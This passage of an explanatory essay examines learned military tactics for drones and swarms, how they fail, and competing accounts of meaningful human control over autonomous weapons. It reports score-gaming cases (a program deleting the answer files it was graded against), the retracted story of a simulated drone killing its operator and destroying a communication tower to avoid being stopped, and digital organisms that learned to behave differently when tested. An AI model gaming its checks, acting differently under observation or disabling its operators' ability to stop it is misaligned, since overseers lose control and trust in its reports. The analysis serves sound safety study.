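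DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft while AI flew it. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that worked on the project, presents this as a sign of growing trust. At about the same time, an Air Force officer told Breaking Defense that there was no way yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

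AI agents have since flown other aircraft. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that an AI agent from the German company Helsing had flown its Gripen E fighter in three tests, the last of them against a crewed Gripen. The announcement is evidence that the software can fly the aircraft in a combat exercise, but not that it fights better than a pilot. The test in which the uncrewed American jet fired at a digital target doesn't show this either, because the jet had no human opponent.

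### Learned tactics for swarms

Palmas's study is closer to the defence of a power station than EURISKO's battles between imaginary ships or the one-on-one dogfights. In his simulation, 50 drones attack three zones of different value, defended by four guns. Across 500 simulated attacks, the drones did an average of 52.14 per cent of the possible damage when a hand-written rule selected the guns' targets and 40.70 per cent when the learned policy did, a reduction of about 22 per cent.

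Palmas's own hand-written rule was not a strong one. It ranks drones by their explosive power and their closeness to valuable zones, and gives each drone the same score for all four guns. The score doesn't account for the drone's speed or the time a gun needs to turn towards it. The learned policy received the angle of every gun and several successive positions of each drone, from which it could infer speed. As in AlphaDogfight, the winner had better information. The policy kept the guns on target 67 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the rule, so some of its advantage may come from taking the guns' movement into account, which an engineer could add to a hand-written rule.

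Palmas mentions that real systems also use greedy methods, but he compares the policy only with his own rule and random choice. He does not compare it with a human defender either. A fast assignment program that recalculates whenever the situation changes would be a harder test, because these programs come very close to the optimum when the problem is static. Palmas intends the policy to advise an operator, who would approve or change its choices. But in his simulation the drones start about 100 metres from the guns, and the fastest can reach them in little more than three seconds, so an operator could hardly change anything in time.

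The attackers in this study follow preset paths, so they never react to the defence. The training and test attacks also come from the same generator, with the same zones and mix of drones. Good results on new attacks of that kind don't show how the policy would cope with an enemy who had studied it.

Demir and Ure's swarms fight on a two-dimensional map. In one scenario 100 defenders face 50 attackers, and in two others each side has 50. After six hours of training on a laptop, the learned policy eliminated every attacker in all three. But Demir and Ure ran no other method on the same scenarios, so we don't know whether a simple rule, such as sending every defender after the nearest attacker, would have done as well. They write that the policy still needs tests against enemies that act intelligently, and suggest having policies compete with each other.

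These swarm studies show that, in simulation, a learned policy can clearly beat a simple hand-written rule when the attackers don't adapt. Neither study included any people, so they don't show that learned swarm tactics beat those of experienced people. They also don't describe a tactic that would surprise an expert. Palmas says his policy learned to shield valuable zones and share work among the guns, which a competent officer would also try to do.

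The shortage of time is a reason to automate the choice of targets, but not to prefer learned rules to written ones, because a hand-written program can also choose targets in a fraction of a second. A better reason to use learning is that it might find good plans where written methods have trouble, such as when vehicles see different things or the enemy adapts. That is plausible, but neither of these two simulations includes an adaptive enemy.

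A convincing test would give the same sensor data to a learned policy, a good assignment program and a trained crew using that program. All three would face attackers who could change their methods between rounds, first in a simulator and then with real vehicles. The move from simulator to real vehicles is already possible for some kinds of flight. Palmas cites a 2022 study in which Batra and colleagues trained a group of small quadcopters in simulation to fly in formation and to pursue and evade. The learned policies then worked on real quadcopters without further training. This result is encouraging for coordinated flight, but the study involved no weapons and no choice of what to attack.

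## When do learned tactics do what nobody intended?

Training raises a policy's score in a simulation against simulated opponents. The policy can therefore go wrong because the score omits something people care about, because the world differs from the simulation, or because a real enemy finds a weakness that no simulated opponent exploited. Vehicles in a swarm can also do harm together even when each behaves acceptably on its own.

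### A score that leaves something out

Suppose a policy defends a power station, and its score counts only damage to the station. The policy can fire at a drone early, over a village, and stop it 95 per cent of the time, or wait until the drone is over open fields and stop it 90 per cent of the time. If the drone would do 10 units of damage, firing early prevents 9.5 units on average and waiting prevents 9. Training therefore pushes the policy towards firing over the village every time, although nobody decided to endanger the village. The score leaves out harm from falling debris. If that harm averages 2 units over the village, firing early is worth only 7.5 units, and waiting would be better.

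In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk. Instead, the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling moved them quickly enough to score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and many similar cases from the researchers involved.

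Correcting a score can open a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were motionless towers. He then scored them by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground, and got creatures shaped like a head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung the foot into the air. In another project, the program GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software and compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received full marks.

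Lehman and colleagues chose surprising cases from 90 submissions, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. The researchers usually noticed the problem because the result looked absurd, and could then correct the score. The policy that fires over the village would be harder to catch, because anyone watching only the power station would see an excellent defence.

The best-known military example is a thought experiment. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a drone that earned points for destroying air defences. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When it lost points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it, as Gizmodo Australia recounts. Hamilton had presented this as a simulation, but after the story spread he said that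 he "mis-spoke" and that "We've never run that experiment", according to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

Kayser and Pletsch argue that the important point is that the test could have happened, whether or not it did. The score would indeed reward disobedience. If there are ten targets worth a point each and the operator forbids three, obeying earns 7 points and cutting the link earns 10. But a policy could learn to cut the link only if engineers had built a simulation in which the drone could attack a tower and orders stopped arriving once the tower fell. The story illustrates how a bad score can reward a terrible action, but it isn't evidence of how likely a real training run is to produce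 one.

### A simulator that differs from the world

Sims's creatures would fall over in a real field too, so the flaw was in his score. Other tactics work only inside the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cable that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier, with a score that rewarded gentle stops. The search quickly found solutions that scored almost perfectly. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator treated this as no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

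Even a simulator without such a bug simplifies the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists friction, wear, turbulence and falling battery voltage among the things simulators get wrong or leave out. Simulated people usually follow preset movements and simple reactions, and a policy may come to depend on that behaviour. For example, if simulated civilians always run away from an explosion, a policy trained among them may respond wrongly to people who run towards one to help the wounded.

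*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on a real swarm. The researchers evolved neural networks in simulation to control 20 small unarmed robots in five tasks, such as foraging and finding shelter, then ran the same networks unchanged on real robots. All the evolved networks clearly beat random movement in simulation, but did only marginally better than it on the real robots. The researchers had taken the usual precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting positions.

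The simulator was reasonably accurate, since the random rule performed about the same in simulation and on real robots. But the evolved networks relied on details it got wrong. Simulated robots slid past one another and along walls, whereas real ones got stuck. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, which disrupted their orderly circling. Crowding made both problems worse, so this part of the gap between simulation and reality would be hard to find by testing one robot at a time.

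A rival method lost much less performance on the real robots. It also used automated search, but it could only combine simple behaviours people had written beforehand, such as "stop" or "move towards the light", so it had fewer ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. This is good evidence for restricting what a search may produce, though it comes from five simple tasks and fairly small robots.

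Some learned policies work despite the gap. The quadcopters that Batra and colleagues trained in simulation flew well in reality, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies trained largely in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. They add that a policy can transfer from an imperfect simulator if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. But racing is a favourable case, because nobody redesigns the course to exploit how the drone flies.

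### An opponent who looks for the weakness

The clearest evidence of what such an opponent can do comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary used less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo and won over 97 per cent of games at a setting where KataGo is superhuman. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the whole ring is about to be captured.

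KataGo's self-play had not exposed this weakness because both sides shared it. Neither side threatened rings, so neither had a reason to learn to defend them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining the defender for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

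| Defence | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Attack positions added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The program retrained for nine rounds beat nearly all the adversaries it had already met. Another newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games against it when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to resist. But attacks using a slightly different ring often beat the program again, although people found the variants about equally easy to handle.

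An enemy in war would have a harder job than these researchers, who could query a copy of the program as often as they liked. That access matters, because without further training the original adversary won only 2.5 per cent of games against the new type of network at 512 steps. But militaries can't count on keeping their software secret. Ukrainian officials say they read the unencrypted module from the Zaporizhzhia drone, and an enemy could run a captured policy in simulation just as the researchers ran KataGo.

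An enemy can also remove options, as jamming does when it stops a vehicle from calling for help. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this in small versions of poker, with an adversary that learns which of a player's actions to block and when. Under attack, one policy, trained with a neural-network version of the method that Julia Robinson analysed in 1951, went from losing an average of about 0.06 per game to losing 1.9. Policies did not recover even after three times as much training under attack. This is partly because even a perfect player may lose when the adversary keeps blocking the best move.

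*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL, a defence that retrains a policy to resist attack, works when one attacker faces one defender, their interests are directly opposed, and the defender already knows the attacker's policy. Swarm combat would rarely meet all three conditions.

### Vehicles that behave acceptably alone

Suppose ten interceptors each follow the rule "fire at the drone that would do the most damage". The rule is sensible for a single interceptor. But if ten drones arrive and the interceptors don't communicate, all ten interceptors fire at the same drone and the other nine drones get through. Testing the interceptors one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each one works correctly.

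Learned habits can cause the same kind of failure. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy that scored 240 in a cooperative game when its partner was a copy of itself. The copies had come to rely on moving around each other clockwise. With a partner that broke this convention, the score fell to 4.6. The researchers searched for a partner this bad, so an ordinary one would probably lower the score less. Still, the result is a warning for projects like Swarm Forge, which was meant to get drones from different makers to work together.

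Groups can also develop preferences that don't show up when the members are tested separately. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model meet in random pairs and name a letter, with a reward if both named the same one. Each copy remembered its last five meetings. The groups settled on a shared letter, but some letters won far more often than others, even when the copies had shown no significant preference in their first choice.

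The cause was how the models reacted to experience. In one two-letter test, a copy with a mixed record of past meetings chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the mirror image of that record, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. So the individual copies did have a bias, but a test of their first choice could not detect it. Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always named the other letter, and with enough of them the whole group switched. These were chat models, and a preference for a letter is harmless, but a drone swarm that settles on a shared reading of an unclear radar contact could go wrong in a similar way.

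A damaged vehicle that stays in contact can be worse for a group than one that disappears. If the middle one of the three patrol boats gets stuck at the 10-metre mark, its neighbours keep adjusting to it and settle at 5 and 55, leaving gaps of 45 metres. If the stuck boat dropped out, the other two would spread out again and no gap would exceed 34 metres. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* cites experiments in which partly failed robots disrupted a swarm because they could still influence the others. *A study of error diversity in robotic swarms for task partitioning* points out that healthy robots also make varied errors and are often hard to tell from faulty ones, which makes the faulty ones hard to remove.

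### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose engineers run a policy through 3,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of passing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3/n after n trials without a failure. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

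This is a limit, not an estimate, because a policy that fails once in 10,000 trials would still have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. A failure rate of one in a thousand is also not necessarily small. If a defence fires forty times in an attack, and each shot independently has a one in a thousand chance of hitting something it should not, there is a 4 per cent chance of at least one such mistake.

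The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an adapting enemy changes the conditions. A pattern of approach that makes the policy fail might occur by chance in only one attack in a million, so the 3,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it in every attack, and the policy will then fail nearly every time. Similarly, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was useless for predicting how it would do against the adversary.

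If all 30 vehicles in a swarm carry the same policy and face the same weather and enemy, one bad situation can make them all fail together. A hundred exercises with that swarm may then provide only 100 independent trials rather than 3,000, which puts the limit at 3 per cent instead of 0.1. The number of possible situations also grows with the size of the group. An enemy can knock out three of 30 vehicles in 4,060 different ways, so 3,000 trials would not cover even these losses once each. If each vehicle has a 1 per cent chance of a partial fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 10 per cent in a group of 10 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* cites work showing that faults can make swarms perform less well as they grow.

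Repeated testing can select for behaviour that appears only during the test. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying there, then copied quickly once they were back in their usual environment. This required no plan to deceive, since the test removed every fast copier that behaved the same way in both places. Engineers who retrain a weapon's policy until it passes a fixed set of trials risk selecting for one that behaves differently outside them, so the final test should use situations that played no part in training.

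### What explanation and proof can add

Kayser and Pletsch want the people who use a weapon to be able to predict and explain its effects. Researchers can look inside a neural network with a probe, a small program trained to read information from the network's internal numbers. A probe on a chess-playing network might recover the position of every piece. This would show that the network contains the information, but it might not use it to choose moves.

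*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes two attacks that test whether a network has fully learned the rules of chess. The first plays legal moves chosen to make the board position that a probe reads from the network as wrong as possible. If the network relies on that position, it should start to make illegal moves. The second picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. A single illegal move proves that the network has not fully learned the rules, but if both attacks fail, a better one might still succeed.

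People may explain a flaw correctly and still be unable to fix it. They understand KataGo's mistake with rings well enough to teach novices how to avoid it, but three defences failed to remove it.

Formal verification, by contrast, can cover every input in a stated range because it computes what a network could do instead of running examples. If a step calculates 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. The work grows quickly because many units in a typical network switch between "on" and "off", and 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks of that size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved some of the desired properties and found inputs that violated others. They also proved that verifying such networks is, in general, NP-complete, like weapon-target assignment.

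Engineers can only prove properties that they can state mathematically. They can try to prove that a system never fires outside certain coordinates, but not that it never fires at a civilian, because nobody can list all the sensor readings that a civilian might produce. A proof about a whole engagement also needs a mathematical model of the vehicles, the weather and the enemy, and that model, like a simulator, can differ from the real world.

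Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a hard rule can block one failure without preventing others. Their first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing its turn too early. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the trick never worked again. The next adversary found the ring attack. Strict rules about where and when a weapon may fire could likewise exclude particular failures for certain, but the policy could still behave badly within those rules.

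### People are unpredictable too

A defender of learned tactics can fairly reply that nobody has put a human commander through 3,000 trials either, and that people make mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes misread good data, and experienced players of Lenat's war game overlooked fleets that won a national tournament. In some ways a policy is easier to test than an officer, who gets tired, remembers the last exercise and eventually leaves for another post. Engineers can freeze a policy, run it overnight and repeat the same situation exactly.

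People's mistakes vary more than those of copies of a policy, which all make the same ones, but people can share mistakes too. Armies train them to act alike, and the Patriot units shared the habit of defaulting to the automated settings. The Go experiments show that people and policies also differ in how they recover. A person who loses to the ring attack can learn the general idea from a short explanation, whereas programs retrained on many examples kept losing to new versions of it. In war, people's advantage depends on having time between attacks to work out what went wrong, so it is little help to a crew with seconds to respond.

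The reply is therefore a good argument against demanding perfection from learned tactics, but not against testing them. It also gives too much weight to average performance. Suppose a policy normally lets 10 per cent of drones through and a human crew lets 30 per cent through. If an enemy trick raises the policy's figure to 90 per cent and leaves the crew's unchanged, the policy does worse overall once the enemy uses the trick in more than a quarter of attacks. An enemy who knows the trick has every reason to use it in every attack.

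## What is meaningful human control?

A commander who can't foresee every mistake a weapon might make can still decide where to use it, for how long and against what. Since 2013, the debate over whether such decisions are enough has mostly been about "meaningful human control". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the important question is how and to what extent people keep control of a process, not where they are in relation to a decision.

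### An answer to British policy

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised in Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, the campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise was too ambiguous. The group quoted a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper about drones that look for a type of target and report what they find to a supervisor. According to the ministry, letting such a drone fire without asking anyone would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. A person would still have set the drone's mission, so a government could claim that the weapon was under human control. Article 36 considered that clearly insufficient and called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

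It listed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

As the phrase spread, many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". A 2014 paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, points out that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. An army might be able to test a weapon, lock it away and switch it off without having any say in which vehicle it hits in a particular attack.

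### Four cases

The main accounts of meaningful human control are easier to compare on the same examples:

- A warship on the open sea has set its close-in defence gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles. An officer supervises and can stop it.
- A loitering munition circles over a city for up to two hours, out of contact, looking for one type of military vehicle.
- An operator approves strikes from a machine's list, one every few seconds.
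- A swarm of thirty interceptors guards a power station against drones. A commander has set the area, the type of target and the duration, and the interceptors divide the targets among themselves. A supervisor can recall them all.

### What the operator knows

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences, so this is not meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the ways soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use force, and conclude that meaningful control has three components:

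1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, proposed in 2014. The standard required full awareness of the target area and a way to stop an attack quickly. They object that people have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a catapult's stone after launching it. If hardly any weapon in history meets a definition, it doesn't help identify what is new about autonomy.

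This is a good argument against requiring a stop button on every weapon, but it's weaker for weapons that search for their targets. A stone lands within seconds, roughly where someone aimed it. The munition over the city may strike two hours after launch, at a vehicle its user has never seen. Suppose the commander knows that a street is empty at launch and that there is a 2 per cent chance each minute of a civilian arriving. The chance that someone has arrived is about 10 per cent after five minutes, 70 per cent after an hour and 91 per cent after two. The munition therefore probably fails the second component, even though Horowitz and Scharre don't require that anyone can recall it.

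The ship's gun meets the test for meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind, and say people control them by setting the rules, switching the system on and watching it. The operator with the list seems to be in much the same position as the person with the light bulb, unless other people have already checked the targets, because Horowitz and Scharre allow operators to rely on decisions made by others.

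The swarm could also pass, but the third component is harder to meet if the swarm has no central planner. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, notes that swarms without one cope best with jamming but are less predictable.

### Where one attack ends

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) extend control to the time before and after an attack. Beforehand, designers, buyers and trainers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent. During the attack, a commander needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, and must act while it is still relevant. There must also be a way to intervene in time, though Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by another system as well as by a human. Afterwards, people must answer for the outcome.

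Roff and Moyes's strictest demand is that a person judge each attack separately. They infer this from the law of armed conflict, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. General orders from higher up the chain of command can't replace human judgement at the tactical level, where forces carry out particular attacks.

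Suppose the swarm stops a wave of forty drones at 10 p.m., and another comes at 2 a.m. Roff and Moyes would probably require a new order for the second wave. Horowitz and Scharre do not specify the level at which people must exercise control, so under their account one informed decision could cover the whole night. The same problem arises if the crew leaves the ship's gun in automatic mode for a week.

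The strictness of Roff and Moyes's rule depends on the definition of an attack, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how long an attack can last or how far apart its targets can be. A government could call the whole night one attack, and the rule would then require only one order. Roff and Moyes warn against stretching the word this way because commanders would know less and less about what they are authorising.

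Human control over the city munition is weak by Roff and Moyes's account, because they expect commanders to be less able to predict outcomes when a weapon operates over a wider area, for longer and in more complex surroundings. The list operator also lacks meaningful control, because Roff and Moyes start from the premise that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense.

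### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose severe fear of open spaces stops them from going outside to help a stranger, even though they see a good reason to, lacks this control. The paper applies the idea to people and machines acting together and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

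The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It would also have to respond correctly if the facts were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, if the presence of children is a reason to hold fire, a weapon that fires at a target with no children nearby satisfies the tracking condition only if it would have held fire had children been there.

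The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander alone is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what it can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap.

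Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a captain who understands the defence gun and switches it on can be responsible for a shot that the gun fires faster than anyone can think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore don't require a human decision just before each attack. They also don't think it is enough to follow official procedures, because commanders may do so without understanding the weapon.

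The gun at sea can meet both conditions, partly because its surroundings are simple. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can improve tracking by changing the environment instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Similarly, the gun could be used only well away from civilian traffic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think current systems can't respond to all the morally important facts in a place like a city, so the munition over the city fails the tracking condition.

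Their account gives a less obvious answer about the operator with the list. The operator's approval adds little, but control could come from someone else, such as a commander who understands how the software makes mistakes and accepts responsibility for them. Who or what goes on the list would also have to depend on the right facts about each person or object. For the swarm, control depends on whether the group as a whole tracks the commander's reasons, which it fails to do if all the interceptors fire at the same drone.

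Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as commanders. In Verbruggen's comparison of two American air defence systems, commanders of ships with Aegis write their own limits for each deployment, while Patriot operators choose among modes that others have programmed. On one view Verbruggen reports, Aegis reflects the intent of the mission commander, and Patriot that of its designers and testers. Both systems could satisfy the tracking condition, even though a Patriot operator has much less say than an Aegis commander.

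The account also has the odd consequence that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control. Suppose a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers to carry out such an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that both conditions are satisfied, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. They accept this because they regard control as necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient. A treaty that required only control in their sense would leave it to other laws to prohibit that attack.

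### The pilot who never sees the target

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof thinks most people in this debate focus on the wrong person. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she describes an ordinary mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night. The pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the compound and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

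If meaningful human control depended on what the pilot knew, this routine attack by a crewed aircraft might not qualify. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed. Different people choose objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and select weapons, and the pilot does only part of the work. She would therefore ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

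Her example is awkward for Roff and Moyes because the people who approved the compound worked at the operational level, above the tactical level where Roff and Moyes want the judgement to be made. Roff and Moyes could reply that the planners had judged this particular attack, and that their rule is meant to exclude general orders that cover many attacks. That reply seems fair, but it implies that the specificity of the decision matters, not the rank or location of the person who made it.

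Distributed control works well here because the compound doesn't move, so staff can check it on Monday and the pilot can bomb it on Tuesday. Staff can't check the target of the munition over the city in advance, because they know only the type of vehicle and the area. For the operator with the list, Ekelhof's approach shifts attention to whoever compiled and checked it. If analysts have examined each target properly, a quick final approval may be no worse than the pilot's. If nobody has, there is little human control anywhere in the process. For the gun and the swarm, the approach shifts attention to the people who wrote the rules and set the limits.

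Responsibility may spread so widely that nobody has enough of it. The tracing condition guards against this by requiring one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Ekelhof's description of military practice contains no such requirement, so an organisation could have control in her sense and still have a responsibility gap. Umbrello (2021) combines control through design with control through military planning, and argues that "full" autonomy then stops being a problem. His argument is convincing for the F-16's compound, but less so for a weapon in a situation that neither its designers nor the planners foresaw.

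### Different levels for different weapons

All these accounts have difficulty setting a single threshold for both a gun at sea and a munition in a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree people must retain responsibility for lethal decisions, but that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. They propose different levels of control for different weapons and uses.

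Such a scheme could let an officer only supervise the ship's gun but require a person to approve the city munition's target. It could require that the operator with the list have enough time to check each target. A person might only need to supervise the swarm while it attacks uncrewed drones over empty ground, but have to approve each target once crewed aircraft are nearby.

The level of control a weapon needs can change during use, for example when a ship leaves the open sea for a busy harbour. Someone then has to notice and switch the ship's gun to the stricter level. Verbruggen warns that changing the level of control in an emergency is especially difficult, because the operator first needs time to understand the situation. A workable scheme would have to start the weapon at the stricter level whenever such a change is likely.

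| | Gun at sea | Munition over a city | Approvals every few seconds | Defensive swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Probably not, because information goes out of date | Not unless others checked the targets | Controlled if people have tested it and understand it |
| Roff and Moyes | Controlled during a single attack | Probably not | Not controlled | Needs a new order for each attack |
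| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled if the captain understands it | Not controlled | Depends on the list and on who answers for it | Depends on how the group behaves as a whole |
| Ekelhof | Depends on who set the rules | Depends on what staff could check beforehand | Depends on who checked the targets | Depends on who set the limits |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Supervision could be enough | Could require approval of the target | Could require time for each check | Could change with the surroundings |

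Horowitz and Scharre explicitly state their verdict on the gun, but all the other verdicts come from applying each account to the case. The accounts come closest to agreeing on the gun and the city munition. They differ more on the operator with the list, the only one of the four cases where a human approves every attack.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (April 2026), Holland Michel blamed the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. Some people take it to mean that a human must keep a hand on the trigger. Others think an engineer who writes part of the targeting software already exercises some of the control. An agreement that two governments can sign with such different ideas in mind won't do much to restrain either of them.

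Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* raises nearly the opposite objection, that one common element of the standard adds nothing to existing law. This element requires commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, which the law of armed conflict already requires. Together, the two objections mean that supporters must either say what the standard adds to existing law or accept that it is redundant.

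Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of meaningful human control without choosing between them. In the first, it is a principle for designing and using weapons that helps armies comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate requirement, and a weapon that lacked it would be illegal even if it could comply with every existing rule.

Critics call the word "meaningful" vague. Roff and Moyes reply that it only marks where negotiators have to decide what kind of control is necessary. Other legal terms also need judgement. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and armies still apply it. But people have argued over "excessive" in many real cases and have much less experience with "meaningful", so the comparison only partly helps. "Meaningful" could work in a treaty that also contained tests or examples.

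Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. A rule based on them might let a weapon search for at most thirty minutes, within two kilometres of a ship, and only for incoming missiles. Inspectors could check whether a weapon has such limits. But a thirty-minute limit may be reckless in a city even if it is cautious on the open sea, so even precise limits have to depend on the surroundings.

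Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness or prejudice might be affecting a decision. Weapons could encourage this by requiring users to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before they can approve an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive or trusted the machine blindly.

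Holland Michel considers this more precise and even measurable. The compulsory check is measurable, but attention is much harder to measure, because a computer log can prove that someone opened a second image but not that they thought about it. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. This would rule out approvals every few seconds, whatever other people had checked beforehand. It would also rule out the ship's gun if each shot needed a mindful decision, but not if switching it on was enough. He doesn't say which act has to be mindful when a weapon fires by itself, so his term leaves open the same question as "meaningful".

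According to Holland Michel, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed "meaningful human deliberation" to make human reasoning essential in decisions to use force. This would also exclude reflexive approvals. But a commander could deliberate for a day and then launch a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Holland Michel keeps the word "control", which helps to exclude such cases.

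### Judgment, good faith and care

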